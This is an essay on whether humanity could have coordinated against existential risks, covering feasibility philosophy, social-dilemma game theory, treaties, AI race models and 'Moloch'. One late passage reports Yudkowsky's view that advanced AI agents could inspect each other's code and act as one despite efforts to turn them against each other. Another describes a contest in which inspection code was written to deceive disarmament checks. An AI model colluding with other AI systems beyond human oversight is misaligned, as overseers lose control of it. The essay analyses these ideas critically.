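# Could Humanity Have Coordinated on Existential Risks, Given the Limits of Human Minds?

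## What it means to ask whether humanity could have coordinated

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and some emerging technologies. Reducing such risks takes coordination, which means that many actors, mostly states but also companies, laboratories and voters, have to adopt a joint course of action and keep to it. People who study these risks disagree about whether humans were ever able to do this. Some think that human minds, or the situations humans find themselves in, made failure the expected result. Others think that the same people would have succeeded under better institutions, and they point to cases where people did coordinate. Some also suspect that luck explains more of the record than either side admits.

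The definition of existential risk is disputed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who formalized the idea in the early 2000s, counts as existential any permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development, including a failure ever to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, by this definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technical progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war next year. They object more broadly that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's ethics, and they want to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. This seems fair, but it matters more for setting priorities than for judging coordination. Nobody has to settle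 the value of technological stagnation to ask whether states could have controlled nuclear weapons. "Loss of prospects" can safely mean something most ethical outlooks would recognize as a disaster, such as a collapse without recovery.

Preventing extinction is a global public good because everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research center at Oxford, drew the standard conclusion that individual nations will tend to underinvest in it. Suppose a measure costs C and is worth B to the world, and one country receives a share s of the benefit. The world gains whenever B > C, but that country gains from paying alone only if sB > C. If s = 0.04 and the measure costs a tenth of its worldwide benefit, the world receives ten times the cost, but the country receives only 40% of what it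 paid.

Preventing extinction is an unusual public good, though, because B is so large. Even a small share of B may exceed the cost, so a selfish great power with an accurate view of the danger could have reason to pay for a lot of prevention by itself. But it can't easily get everyone else to show restraint. Restraint may be a social dilemma, in which each actor gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all lose if all defect. Or it may be an assurance game, in which each actor prefers to cooperate if confident that enough others will.

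### Three senses of "could have"

"Humanity could have coordinated" can mean that people were capable of the necessary acts, that an attempt would probably have succeeded, or that some path led to success from the institutions that existed at the time. One of these can easily be true while another is false. For example, a world authority with the power to inspect every weapons laboratory would not require anyone to have superhuman abilities. It is much less clear whether a serious attempt to found one would have worked, and even if the design were workable, the governments of the day might not have accepted any first step toward it.

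None of this assumes that humanity has already failed. Humans still exist, the risks are unresolved, and "could have" refers to what people were able to do up to now, whether or not they did it.

Philosophers discuss similar distinctions under the name of feasibility. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) proposed two tests for political goals, one binary and one scalar. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva, 2019) restates this account and defends most of it. In the binary sense, an outcome is feasible if an action by some person or organized group would bring it about. Only hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, make an outcome infeasible in this sense. In the scalar sense, an outcome is more feasible the more likely the agent's action is to produce it given soft constraints (economic, institutional and cultural circumstances, and other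 people's motivation). Both judgments can change with time. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it fluently today, but might be able to in a few years if she studies.

It is easy to show that humanity could have coordinated in the binary sense. Lawford-Smith (2011) noted that if feasibility meant only formal possibility, almost every proposal philosophers consider would be feasible, including anarchist and communist ones. For example, no law of physics stops every nuclear state from dismantling its warheads. So the disagreement about existential risk has to be mostly about how likely coordination was to succeed if people tried, and about which paths led to it from actual starting points.

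On this account, other people's motivation is a soft constraint, but an agent's own motivation isn't a constraint at all. The unwillingness of rival governments lowers a single government's odds of success, but it no longer counts as a constraint if all governments together are treated as the agent. Humanity isn't an agent in the required sense, because Silva's collective agents are coordinated groups such as companies and states, not mere aggregates of people. "If humanity had tried" therefore means little until someone specifies who would have to try. A reasonable reading is that enough of the governments, officials and firms with control over a danger had made a sincere and sustained attempt to contain it.

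Probably the strongest objection to the account comes from Wiens, in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*. As Silva reports it, Wiens argues that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is misleading because money, technology, institutions and motivation are all finite. They can be converted into one another only in limited ways, and whatever is used for one goal is unavailable for others, so two goals that are each attainable alone may not be attainable together. Silva replies that resources belong to particular agents (a US senator can advance a healthcare bill far more easily than a group of volunteers can) and that we should first assess one goal at a time, just as we decide whether we can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday without asking whether we could also cook every other dish we like.

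Silva's reply works for cakes and healthcare bills, but it works less well for existential risk, where the goals have to be achieved together. Preventing nuclear war does little good if an engineered pandemic then kills everyone. If there were five independent risks and humanity had a 90 percent chance of containing each, its chance of containing all five would be about 59 percent. Competition between the five efforts for the same diplomats and public attention would lower that further. Showing that people could have handled any given risk is therefore weaker than showing that they could have handled all of them.

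A further worry concerns the phrase "if people had tried". By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe breaks up like this:

P(safe) = P(try) × P(safe | try) + P(no try) × P(safe | no try)

Scalar feasibility concerns only P(safe | try), so a risk could count as highly preventable even if nobody was ever going to try to prevent it. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, an early draft of a rival account, includes barriers that keep agents from trying. Lawford-Smith left these barriers out on the moral ground that people shouldn't escape an obligation by citing their own reluctance. That reason may matter in ethics, but it has no bearing on what would have happened in history.

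### Unwilling or unable

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, argues that being unable to will something is different from being unable to do it, so people's failure to try doesn't show that they couldn't have succeeded. He proposes that a person is able to do a thing if "were she to try and not give up, she would tend to succeed." His example is Bill, who dumps his garbage by the roadside because he is too selfish to take it to the dump. Bill may be incapable of mustering the will, but he could still make the trip, since only his own motivation stands in the way, and it would be silly for him to ask to be excused. Estlund imagines all of humanity queuing up behind Bill with the same plea, and he gives each person the same answer.

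Estlund concludes that human selfishness doesn't refute a demanding theory of justice, meaning a theory of what societies owe their members. Part of his argument carries over to existential risk. The claim that humans are too short-sighted to cooperate may describe what people would not do, and showing that they could not do it requires further evidence. Estlund also observes that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives around them, so a motivational limit seen in one setting may vanish in another.

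The queue argument doesn't carry over to prediction, however. How common a motive is may be irrelevant to blame, but it's close to decisive for predicting what will happen. If Bill alone dumps garbage, the neighbors can clean up after him, but if everyone does it the road is impassable. Estlund accepts something like this, since he calls institutional proposals worthless if they ignore how people actually behave. He borrows a case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter about Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but won't write it if he accepts. Many people conclude that he ought to decline. Similarly, a disarmament treaty that everyone keeps might be the best outcome available, but signing one that others will secretly break might be worse than having none. Showing that a design would work if everyone complied therefore doesn't show that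 coordination was feasible.

The most forceful reply to Estlund is by Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*. He accepts the definition of ability and asks what "try and not give up" means. If it means completing every necessary step, then people who can't do a backflip count as able to do a dive that includes one. If it only means starting, then Bill counts as unable to reach the dump because he keeps turning back halfway out of laziness. According to Wiens, the sensible reading is repeated attempts in good faith. But some people fail even then because they lack motivation. In his example, Claudia writes excellent prose and starts book after book over several years, but despair and lack of confidence stop her each time. Wiens concludes that she can't write a book, and this seems right.

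Wiens's case about groups is closer to the present subject. A paranoid dictator rules by terror. He would fall if as few as two percent of his subjects joined a moderately sustained campaign of resistance, but they don't know this. Maggie is typical of the most committed two percent. She repeatedly resolves to confide in her husband or her closest friend, but each time she stays silent because she fears they may be informants. Wiens infers that Maggie is unable to organize resistance, and that her society is therefore unable to build a democracy, even though the only physical acts required are walking into a public square and speaking.

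According to Wiens's *Rejoinder to Estlund* (2016), Estlund replied that his opponents themselves rely on the idea that being able to do something means succeeding if one tries. Philosophers still use these terms differently. In *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, Southwood describes an imaginary country where redistribution is infeasible because the middle-class majority can't bring themselves to work as hard for less money. For him, then, something can be infeasible because people are unable to will it.

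Wiens seems to be right on the narrow point that honest, repeated failure is evidence of inability, even when the obstacle is psychological. But this sets a demanding standard for claiming that humanity was unable to coordinate, because it requires a record of good-faith attempts that failed, not just neglect. Maggie's case illustrates a psychological inability but also how it might be removed. Her own fear and her ignorance of how many others feel as she does both hold her back, and Wiens leaves open that new evidence about the risks might give her the ability she lacks. A safe way to find out how many people agree could make an incapable society capable without changing anyone's character.

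### Limits of minds and bad incentives

People who say humans are bad at coordinating on existential risks cite four kinds of limits. First, people misjudge harms that are very large or very rare. A danger with a one in a thousand chance of striking each year seems negligible in any given year, but it has an almost 10 percent chance of striking within a century. Second, people struggle to plan far ahead. They may understand a danger well and still put off measures that would make them safer in thirty years. Third, they have limited concern for strangers and descendants, who make up nearly everyone with a stake in human survival. Fourth, they find it hard to sustain trust among many actors. Friends can watch each other and remember who kept a promise, but this is harder for nearly two hundred governments, most of whose officials will never meet.

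All of these are cognitive limits in a broad sense, covering attention, reasoning, foresight, concern and trust. Bad incentives, by contrast, come from the rewards and penalties that a situation attaches to actions, and they would cause problems even for flawless reasoners. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing the people involved with flawless reasoners who are patient and perfectly informed, but who have the same goals and face the same payoffs. If they would also have built the weapon or skipped the vaccine stockpile, the fault lies in the incentives.

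Cognitive limits and incentives are hard to separate in practice. A minister who ignores a slow-moving danger may be short-sighted, or she may see the danger clearly but expect that spending money on it would lose her the next election. If voters would punish her because they are short-sighted, their cognitive limit has created an incentive for her. Limited concern for strangers is the hardest case to classify, because how much people care about others partly determines which payoffs matter to them. This report treats it as a limit of minds because people would bring it to any institution, though institutions may be able to work around it. The distinction matters because better information may correct a misjudgment but will not change the behavior of a government that already understands the danger and benefits from taking the risk.

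### Three explanations of the record

Structural pessimism is the view that human nature or the structure of the situation made coordination failure the expected result. A careful pessimist accepts that humans cooperate, but says that cooperation usually depends on people dealing with each other repeatedly, being able to see cheating, getting quick feedback, and surviving their mistakes to learn from them. Existential risks remove many of these conditions. Nobody can learn from extinction, a single defector may be enough to cause disaster, and safety has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. Institutions could help, but building a strong international institution requires coordination among the same distrustful parties, so appealing to better institutions risks assuming that those parties can coordinate.

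Institutional optimists hold that humans, with the minds they have, could have coordinated well enough under achievable institutions. Their best argument is that people have never relied on unaided minds for anything difficult. A safety agency can pay someone to worry about rare events so that the public needn't, inspectors can check compliance when the parties don't trust each other, and a treaty with trade penalties can give a government reason to comply even if it cares nothing for foreigners. Institutions can also grow in small steps, each giving the parties a reason to take the next, so a world authority need not appear all at once. But to show that better institutions were achievable, optimists have to show how they could have developed from the ones that existed, not just that they would have worked.

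The third view is that outcomes depended largely on luck. If the chances of success were middling, the same people under the same institutions could have ended up safe or dead depending on which officer was on duty or which component failed. Survival would then be weak evidence of anyone's skill, especially since only survivors can examine the record, which is a selection effect. Estlund observes that someone who draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck has proved that drawing it was possible, but hasn't shown that she has the ability to do so. Similarly, humanity's survival through several decades with nuclear weapons shows that survival was possible, but not that humanity was able to coordinate.

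Someone might combine these views, being a pessimist about one risk and an optimist about another. Comparing how the same minds perform under different arrangements can help separate the views. If they succeed under some arrangements and fail under others, cognition alone does not determine the outcome. The comparison is only informative if the tasks are similarly difficult and the successes are frequent enough that luck is a poor explanation. Even then, a pessimist could reasonably argue that the limits of human minds may also restrict which arrangements humans can build. Maggie's neighbors would do better with a safe way to count heads, but someone would have to set it up while the dictator was watching.

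## Why rational actors can fail to prevent a shared disaster

Game theorists usually assume that actors know the payoffs, reason without error and pick whatever serves their goals best. Real governments aren't like this, but the assumption isolates the part of the problem that comes from incentives.

The basic model is the N-player social dilemma. Each of N players either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Let U_i(x, s) be the payoff to player i from choosing x when everyone else's choices are s. The situation is a social dilemma if both of these hold for every player:

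U_i(D, s) > U_i(C, s), whatever s is

U_i(everyone cooperates) > U_i(everyone defects)

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, so the only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody would want to change alone) is for everyone to defect. Yet all the players would have been better off if everyone had cooperated.

Suppose ten states can each pay 1 toward a safety measure, and each contribution gives all ten states, including the one that paid, a benefit of 0.3. A state that contributes is 0.7 worse off than if it refused, however many others contribute, because its payment of 1 brings it only 0.3 in return. If all ten contribute, each receives 3 for its payment of 1 and comes out 2 ahead. If all ten refuse, each gets 0. The states can therefore end up with the worse outcome even though each of them understands the situation.

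### Commons, interest groups and armies

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known version of the argument. He imagined herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. If there are N herders and the animal earns 1 and does damage d, its owner bears only d/N of the damage. He therefore adds it whenever d/N is below 1, even if d is far above 1 and the group loses overall. The other herders do the same until the pasture is ruined.

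Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", such as laws and taxes. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that Hardin thought only a state could solve the problem, either by managing the resource or by enforcing private property. If Hardin were right, risks that arise between states would be harder to prevent, because no government has authority over all the states involved.

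The economist Mancur Olson applied similar reasoning to unions, lobbies and other organizations. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group won't voluntarily act on their common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. They need coercion or a separate reward that goes only to contributors, so he thought unions usually couldn't survive without some form of compulsory membership. Many social scientists had previously assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the situation as an N-person prisoner's dilemma, which is the social dilemma above. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom wrote that people soon called Olson's claim the "zero contribution thesis", though her own field studies found many groups that do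 manage shared resources.

That label leaves out Olson's exception for small groups, which matters here because only a few states can build the most dangerous weapons. In a small group, one member may benefit enough to provide some of the good by itself. If one of the ten states received 1.2 from each contribution instead of 0.3, it would contribute even if the other nine did not, and they would still benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He expected small groups to provide some of the good, but usually less than would be best for them.

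He also conceded that altruistic or irrational groups might sometimes act in their common interest, though he thought this rarely mattered in practice. The ten-state example suggests that he may have dismissed the possibility too quickly. A state that valued the other nine's gains at 26 percent of its own would find it worthwhile to contribute, because 0.3 + 0.26 × 2.7 is slightly more than 1. That is a modest degree of altruism, though probably more than most governments show toward foreigners.

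Military competition also makes states fear each other. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbors less safe. Two governments that both want peace may each build up an army because neither can be sure what the other's army is for. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of this problem varies, and that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when mutual cooperation brings large gains, and when each expects the other to cooperate.

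Jervis also argued that the risk of war depends on whether defense is easier than attack and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The risk is greatest when attack is easier and the weapons look alike, because waiting is dangerous and every arms purchase looks like preparation for war. When defense is easier and the weapons look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming others. Geography and technology affect both conditions, so the same leaders could be safe in one decade and close to war in another.

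Jervis used both the prisoner's dilemma and Rousseau's stag hunt to explain the security dilemma, though summaries often treat it only as a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, hunters catch a stag if they all hold their positions and lose it if one runs after a hare. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others will, which makes it an assurance game. Reassurance may therefore be enough, whereas in a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs.

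### Adding a disaster

Now suppose that a disaster will cost each of the ten states 20 unless all of them contribute. A state that expects the other nine to contribute gets 3 − 1 = 2 if it joins them. If it refuses, it gets 2.7 from their contributions but loses 20, for a total of −17.3. Contributing is now its best choice, so the disaster has turned the social dilemma into an assurance game.

But universal refusal remains stable, because a state that contributes alone ends up with −20.7 instead of −20. Contributing always costs a state a net 0.7 and saves it 20 only if all the others contribute, so it should contribute if the probability that they all will is above 0.7/20, or 3.5 percent. If the other nine decide independently, meeting even this low threshold requires each to be about 69 percent likely to contribute. With 189 other states and the same costs, each would have to be about 98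 percent likely to contribute.

The larger problem is that usually nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose the states can't tell how much effort is enough, and each contribution lowers the probability of disaster by 3 percentage points. A state that contributes 1 then avoids an expected loss of 0.6 (3 percent of 20) and gets the ordinary benefit of 0.3. That total of 0.9 is less than the 1 it contributed, so each state does better by refusing and the social dilemma returns. Yet if all ten contributed, the probability of disaster would fall by 30 points and each state would be 8 better off, compared with 2 when there was no disaster to avert.

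The break-even point is again 3.5 percent. A self-interested state refuses to contribute below it and contributes above it regardless of what others do. States that disagree slightly about the science could therefore behave in opposite ways, and a modest underestimate of the danger could lead a state to refuse.

For an existential risk, the loss might be much larger than 20. If it were 10,000, a state would contribute even if this lowered the probability of disaster by only one in ten thousand. Free riding alone therefore can't explain why a great power neglects such a risk. Another factor must be involved, such as leaders who discount the future heavily, don't believe in the danger, or think their restraint would just let a rival take the same risk.

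### Repeated play and treaties

States deal with each other year after year, which can make cooperation rational even in a social dilemma. The main result, known as the folk theorem, is roughly that if players are patient enough, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it, because they can punish defectors later.

Suppose the ten states play the original game every year, with no disaster, and each values next year's payoff at δ times this year's. They all contribute until somebody refuses, and after that nobody contributes again. A state that keeps to the arrangement gets 2 a year, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A state that defects gets 2.7 in the first year and nothing afterward. Cooperating is at least as good if

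2/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.7, which means δ ≥ 0.26.

Almost any government is this patient. But the calculation assumes that the others notice cheating within a year. If cheating stays hidden for L years, the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 0.26, so with ten years of secrecy δ must be at least 0.87. Better inspections can therefore compensate for short-sighted leaders, which is a reason for optimism about institutions.

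Existential risks fit the repeated-game model badly. Cooperation in the model depends on having no known last round, because players would have nothing left to lose in that round and would defect, and expecting this undermines cooperation in earlier rounds. If one defection can kill everyone, there is no later round in which to punish it. Fear of the catastrophe might still deter the defector, but the threat of losing future cooperation can't. The folk theorem shows only that cooperation can be an equilibrium. Permanent refusal to cooperate is also one, and the theorem doesn't show how states could get from one to the other.

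The threatened punishment may not be credible either. If one state stops contributing, the other nine can each still get 9 × 0.3 − 1 = 1.7 a year by continuing to contribute. They would all lose by carrying out the threat, so they have good reason to meet and call it off. A state that expects this can stop contributing with little fear of punishment.

The economist Scott Barrett built his theory of environmental treaties around this problem. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that no outside power enforces. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party has its own reason to keep, given how the others would actually respond if it left. He found that such treaties can have many members when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway, but only a few when the potential gains are large.

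A simplified version using the ten states shows why. Suppose members of a treaty contribute whenever this benefits them as a group. Four members will contribute, because each puts in 1 and gets back 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If one left, the other three would get back only 0.9 each and would stop contributing. The one that left would end up with nothing, so each member prefers to stay. But a treaty of five is unstable, because each member nets 0.5 by staying and would get 1.2 by leaving, since the other four would still contribute. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of benefit.

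| Benefit to each state per contribution | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 |

As contributions become more valuable, a treaty needs fewer members to be worthwhile for those who join, and more countries can free ride. Negotiators may be able to attract more members by asking less of each, so a treaty that nearly every country has signed may have changed very little.

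In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013), Barrett added a catastrophic threshold to his theory and found the same pattern as in the worked example. A treaty can often coordinate countries to stay on the safe side of the threshold if they know where it lies, but free riding returns if its location is uncertain enough.

Barrett's models make cooperation harder than it really is in some ways. They usually treat countries as identical, and they don't let countries link the treaty to anything else they want from each other. He recommended changing the payoffs, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay out. The pessimistic result therefore applies to treaties that rely on the shared benefit alone, and much of diplomacy involves giving countries other reasons to join.

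### When one actor is enough

A group can also fail when everyone in it is well-meaning and wants the same outcome. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called one version of this the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose ten laboratories could each publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. Publishing would be a mistake, but each laboratory has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the benefits outweigh the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is

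1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40 percent.

The decision falls to whichever laboratory is most optimistic, so careful people can act recklessly as a group. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that people in this position defer more to each other's judgment before acting alone. A rule can be more effective than individual caution. If publication needed six of the ten laboratories to agree, the probability of a mistake would fall to about three in a million. The estimates for both lone publication and voting assume that the laboratories err independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to make the same mistake, which makes a lone publisher less likely but also makes voting a weaker safeguard. Still, the same minds would clearly do much better here under different rules, provided that someone can enforce them.

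*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is mainly concerned with enforcement. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial or mixed ones, but there may be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. One of his examples is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make at home. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, about eight thousand people would want to. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent their citizens from doing very dangerous things, no global body can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives.

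Bostrom doesn't claim to know what is in the urn of possible inventions, so his paper doesn't establish how likely coordination is to fail. Its main contribution is to show how much successful coordination might require. If any small group could cause the disaster, agreement among governments would not be enough, and prevention might require very intrusive surveillance. Bostrom recognizes the danger that a tyrant could use the institutions needed for this surveillance.

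Competition can make well-informed actors take risks they would otherwise avoid. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this as a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

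Suppose that two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, that both know this, and that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The weaker team will give up all safety for a chance to win. To stay ahead, the stronger team must then limit its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If instead each team valued a safe victory by its rival at half its own, the weaker team would have less reason to gamble. The stronger team could raise its safety level to 0.6 without provoking a reckless challenge, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40 percent.

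In this model, adding teams or enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead, while teams that don't know where they stand have some reason to be careful. These results assume that one winner takes everything and that more safety always means slower development, which may not be true of every technology.

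### Moloch and inadequate equilibria

Many people in the existential risk community first encountered these ideas through *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander uses the name Moloch for competition that forces everyone to give up things they value. He takes the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, symbolizes modern civilization.

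One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each makes $700. But if one farm switches its filter off, it makes $999 while the rest make $699. The rest then have the same reason to switch theirs off.

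Alexander's essay suggests that whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing some value, those who do will eventually replace those who don't. Assadi gives the spread of agriculture as a possible historical case. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farming societies tended to win fights over land. Few people would have chosen this outcome, but nobody could have chosen a different one for the whole world.

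It is uncertain how far this generalizes. Alexander lists things that hold competition back, including surplus resources and coordination. Assadi adds that many costly practices survive today, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although he suspects this freedom could disappear if growth stops and people return to bare subsistence. He says that any of three conditions could, in principle, stop competition from determining the long-run future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that a society can ignore its rivals. If competition wins whenever all three are absent, multiplying the probabilities of their absence gives a minimum probability that it wins. For example, someone who thinks each has a 60 percent chance of being absent, given that the previous ones are, should put that minimum at about 22 percent.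 Assadi doesn't endorse a particular number, but he argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the conditions to dismiss the possibility.

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist known for his warnings about AI, sorts the causes of more ordinary failures into three groups. Sometimes the people who decide gain little from doing the right thing, or lose by it. Sometimes decision-makers can't get reliable information from the people who have it. And sometimes a system is stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where everyone would benefit if they all changed their behavior together, but nobody can do better by changing alone.

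His main example is a soybean-based formula that American hospitals fed intravenously to infants who couldn't digest food, despite mounting evidence that it damaged their livers and that a fish-oil formula was safer. Researchers would have gotten little credit for running the large confirmatory study that would have settled the matter. People who understood the danger couldn't get attention because the public had no way to tell their warning from all the others. Universities hired people who published in prestigious journals, and those journals preferred new discoveries to replications, so a researcher who ignored this system would only have damaged her own career.

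Yudkowsky's stuck systems are often assurance games. In one of his examples, everyone would leave a classified-ads website for a better one if they could all switch at once. As in the ten-state example with a known threshold, the better outcome would be stable if people could reach it. This makes his diagnosis more hopeful than it would be if the problem were a social dilemma.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired the book but doubted that such mechanisms explain most failures. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he recalls that in about two thirds of his own problems with bureaucracies, one person could have fixed things without making anyone worse off and chose not to. This is one man's recollection, and an official who looks merely obstinate may be afraid of a superior whom the applicant never meets. But the objection is a useful warning against inferring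 a trap from a bad outcome, because someone who has learned these models can find a game that fits almost any failure, including failures that a more thoughtful official would have prevented.

This worry applies to the most ambitious attempt to unify the subject, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper by a single author who wrote it with AI assistance. It proposes five conditions for a "structural tragedy": there are several independent actors, each faces a yes-or-no choice that affects the others, defecting always pays more, universal cooperation would be better for everyone, and enforcement is very difficult. Dasdan claims to prove that failure persists if and only if all five hold. But the last condition amounts to assuming that the available ways of enforcing cooperation don't work, so the persistence of failure follows almost by definition. Not all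 of the paper's cases fit the conditions, either. In a bank run, defecting doesn't always pay more, because a depositor gains by withdrawing only if others are likely to withdraw.

Dasdan then rates each condition at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and takes the geometric mean as a Tragedy Index. Dasdan writes in the abstract that governing transformative AI is harder than historical cases by "orders-of-magnitude", but the index is 3,981 for transformative AI and 1,000 for climate change, bank runs and nuclear security, a ratio of about four. Raising one condition's rating by one step multiplies the index by about 1.6, so the whole gap comes from three steps in ratings that Dasdan assigned by judgment. The conditions may be a helpful checklist, but the index isn't evidence that one problem is harder than another.

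### Would smarter actors coordinate?

These models mostly assume that actors are rational, so greater intelligence would not necessarily help. If geniuses ran all ten states in the original example, each state would still lose a net 0.7 by contributing. Intelligence could even make matters worse by helping states hide violations or invent new weapons. The unilateralist's curse is a partial exception because it depends on errors of judgment, which better reasoning would reduce.

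The usual reply is that intelligent actors can try to change the game by looking for ways to verify what others are doing and to bind themselves to agreements. Assadi develops this reply using the political scientist James Fearon's work on why rational states fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so if they could agree on who would probably win, they should be able to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. Ordinary misjudgment can prevent this. Assadi suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had realized that it wouldn't stay limited. But rational states can also fail to reach a bargain because they have private information or can't make binding commitments.

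Private information is hard to share safely. The United States might want to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, but the evidence could help an enemy find and destroy them. Assadi thinks technology might help. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and states might someday use something similar to disclose only the facts that matter for a bargain. Reliable lie detectors, if anyone can build them, would let leaders prove their intentions. But technology might equally make deception easier, and Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident either way.

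Commitment problems remain even when both sides know everything relevant. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so that country receives 60 percent of the disputed territory. The territory makes it stronger, and it may later demand the rest. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that parties to environmental treaties deposit large sums that they would forfeit by cheating. In the ten-state example, any deposit above 0.7 would make it rational for a member to keep its promise.

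Deposits solve only part of the problem, because a state can still refuse to sign. The ten could agree that the treaty takes effect only if all of them join, but if one holds out, the other nine would gain by going ahead without it, so they would have to bind themselves in advance to walk away. A state could also use the same technology to bind itself first to never contributing, leaving the others to decide whether to proceed. Better commitment is therefore most useful when states can bind themselves jointly, and it may create a new race to commit first if each can do so alone.

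Assadi also considers "treaty bots", machines that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement automatically, but each side would have reason to sabotage them. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which challenges programmers to hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code, worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario. Contestants had to write inspection software that seemed to work correctly but let a country get credit for dismantling fake warheads. The winner's program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon. A competition can't show how often this would happen under an actual treaty, and one of Assadi's colleagues notes that the trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows formal verification. Still, countries would probably find more sophisticated ways to cheat as inspections improved.

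The most optimistic version of the reply concerns future AI systems. Assadi reports that Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to be able to act as one, even if someone tries to turn them against each other. They might show each other their code and alter themselves so they can't break their promises. This is consistent with *Inadequate Equilibria*, since humans can't do either. Assadi isn't convinced, because systems that resemble today's neural networks might understand and control their own workings little better than humans understand their brains.

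Even honest transparency has mixed effects. Shared information makes a peaceful settlement easier to find when two states are bargaining over territory, but the race in *Racing to the Precipice* becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. This is because the states can make a deal, while the teams can only decide how recklessly to compete. Smarter actors would therefore probably do better where they already had a way to enforce agreements. Without one, they would have to create it while still competing, and each would have to trust that the others weren't using the delay to get ahead.

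## Evolutionary arguments that humans are unsuited to global cooperation

Evolutionary arguments are about humans in particular, whereas game theory explains how rational actors of any species could fail to prevent a shared disaster. Natural selection shaped human minds long before anyone could endanger the whole species, so nobody should expect it to have equipped people to prevent extinction. This is hardly controversial, but it isn't enough to justify pessimism, since natural selection didn't equip people to do calculus either, and many of them learn it. Pessimists need further premises to show that people can't compensate, and some of those premises have much better evidence than others.

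### The minimum intelligence for a civilization

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably close to the stupidest biological species that could start a technological civilization. The argument is that a species needs some minimum of intelligence to start one, and that selection raised the intelligence of human ancestors gradually and for other reasons, such as success in hunting and in dealing with each other. Once they passed the minimum, culture began to change much faster than genes. Farming began some 11,500 years ago, or about 460 generations of 25 years, which is little time for brains to improve. The people who now have to manage nuclear weapons are therefore probably about as intelligent as the first farmers.

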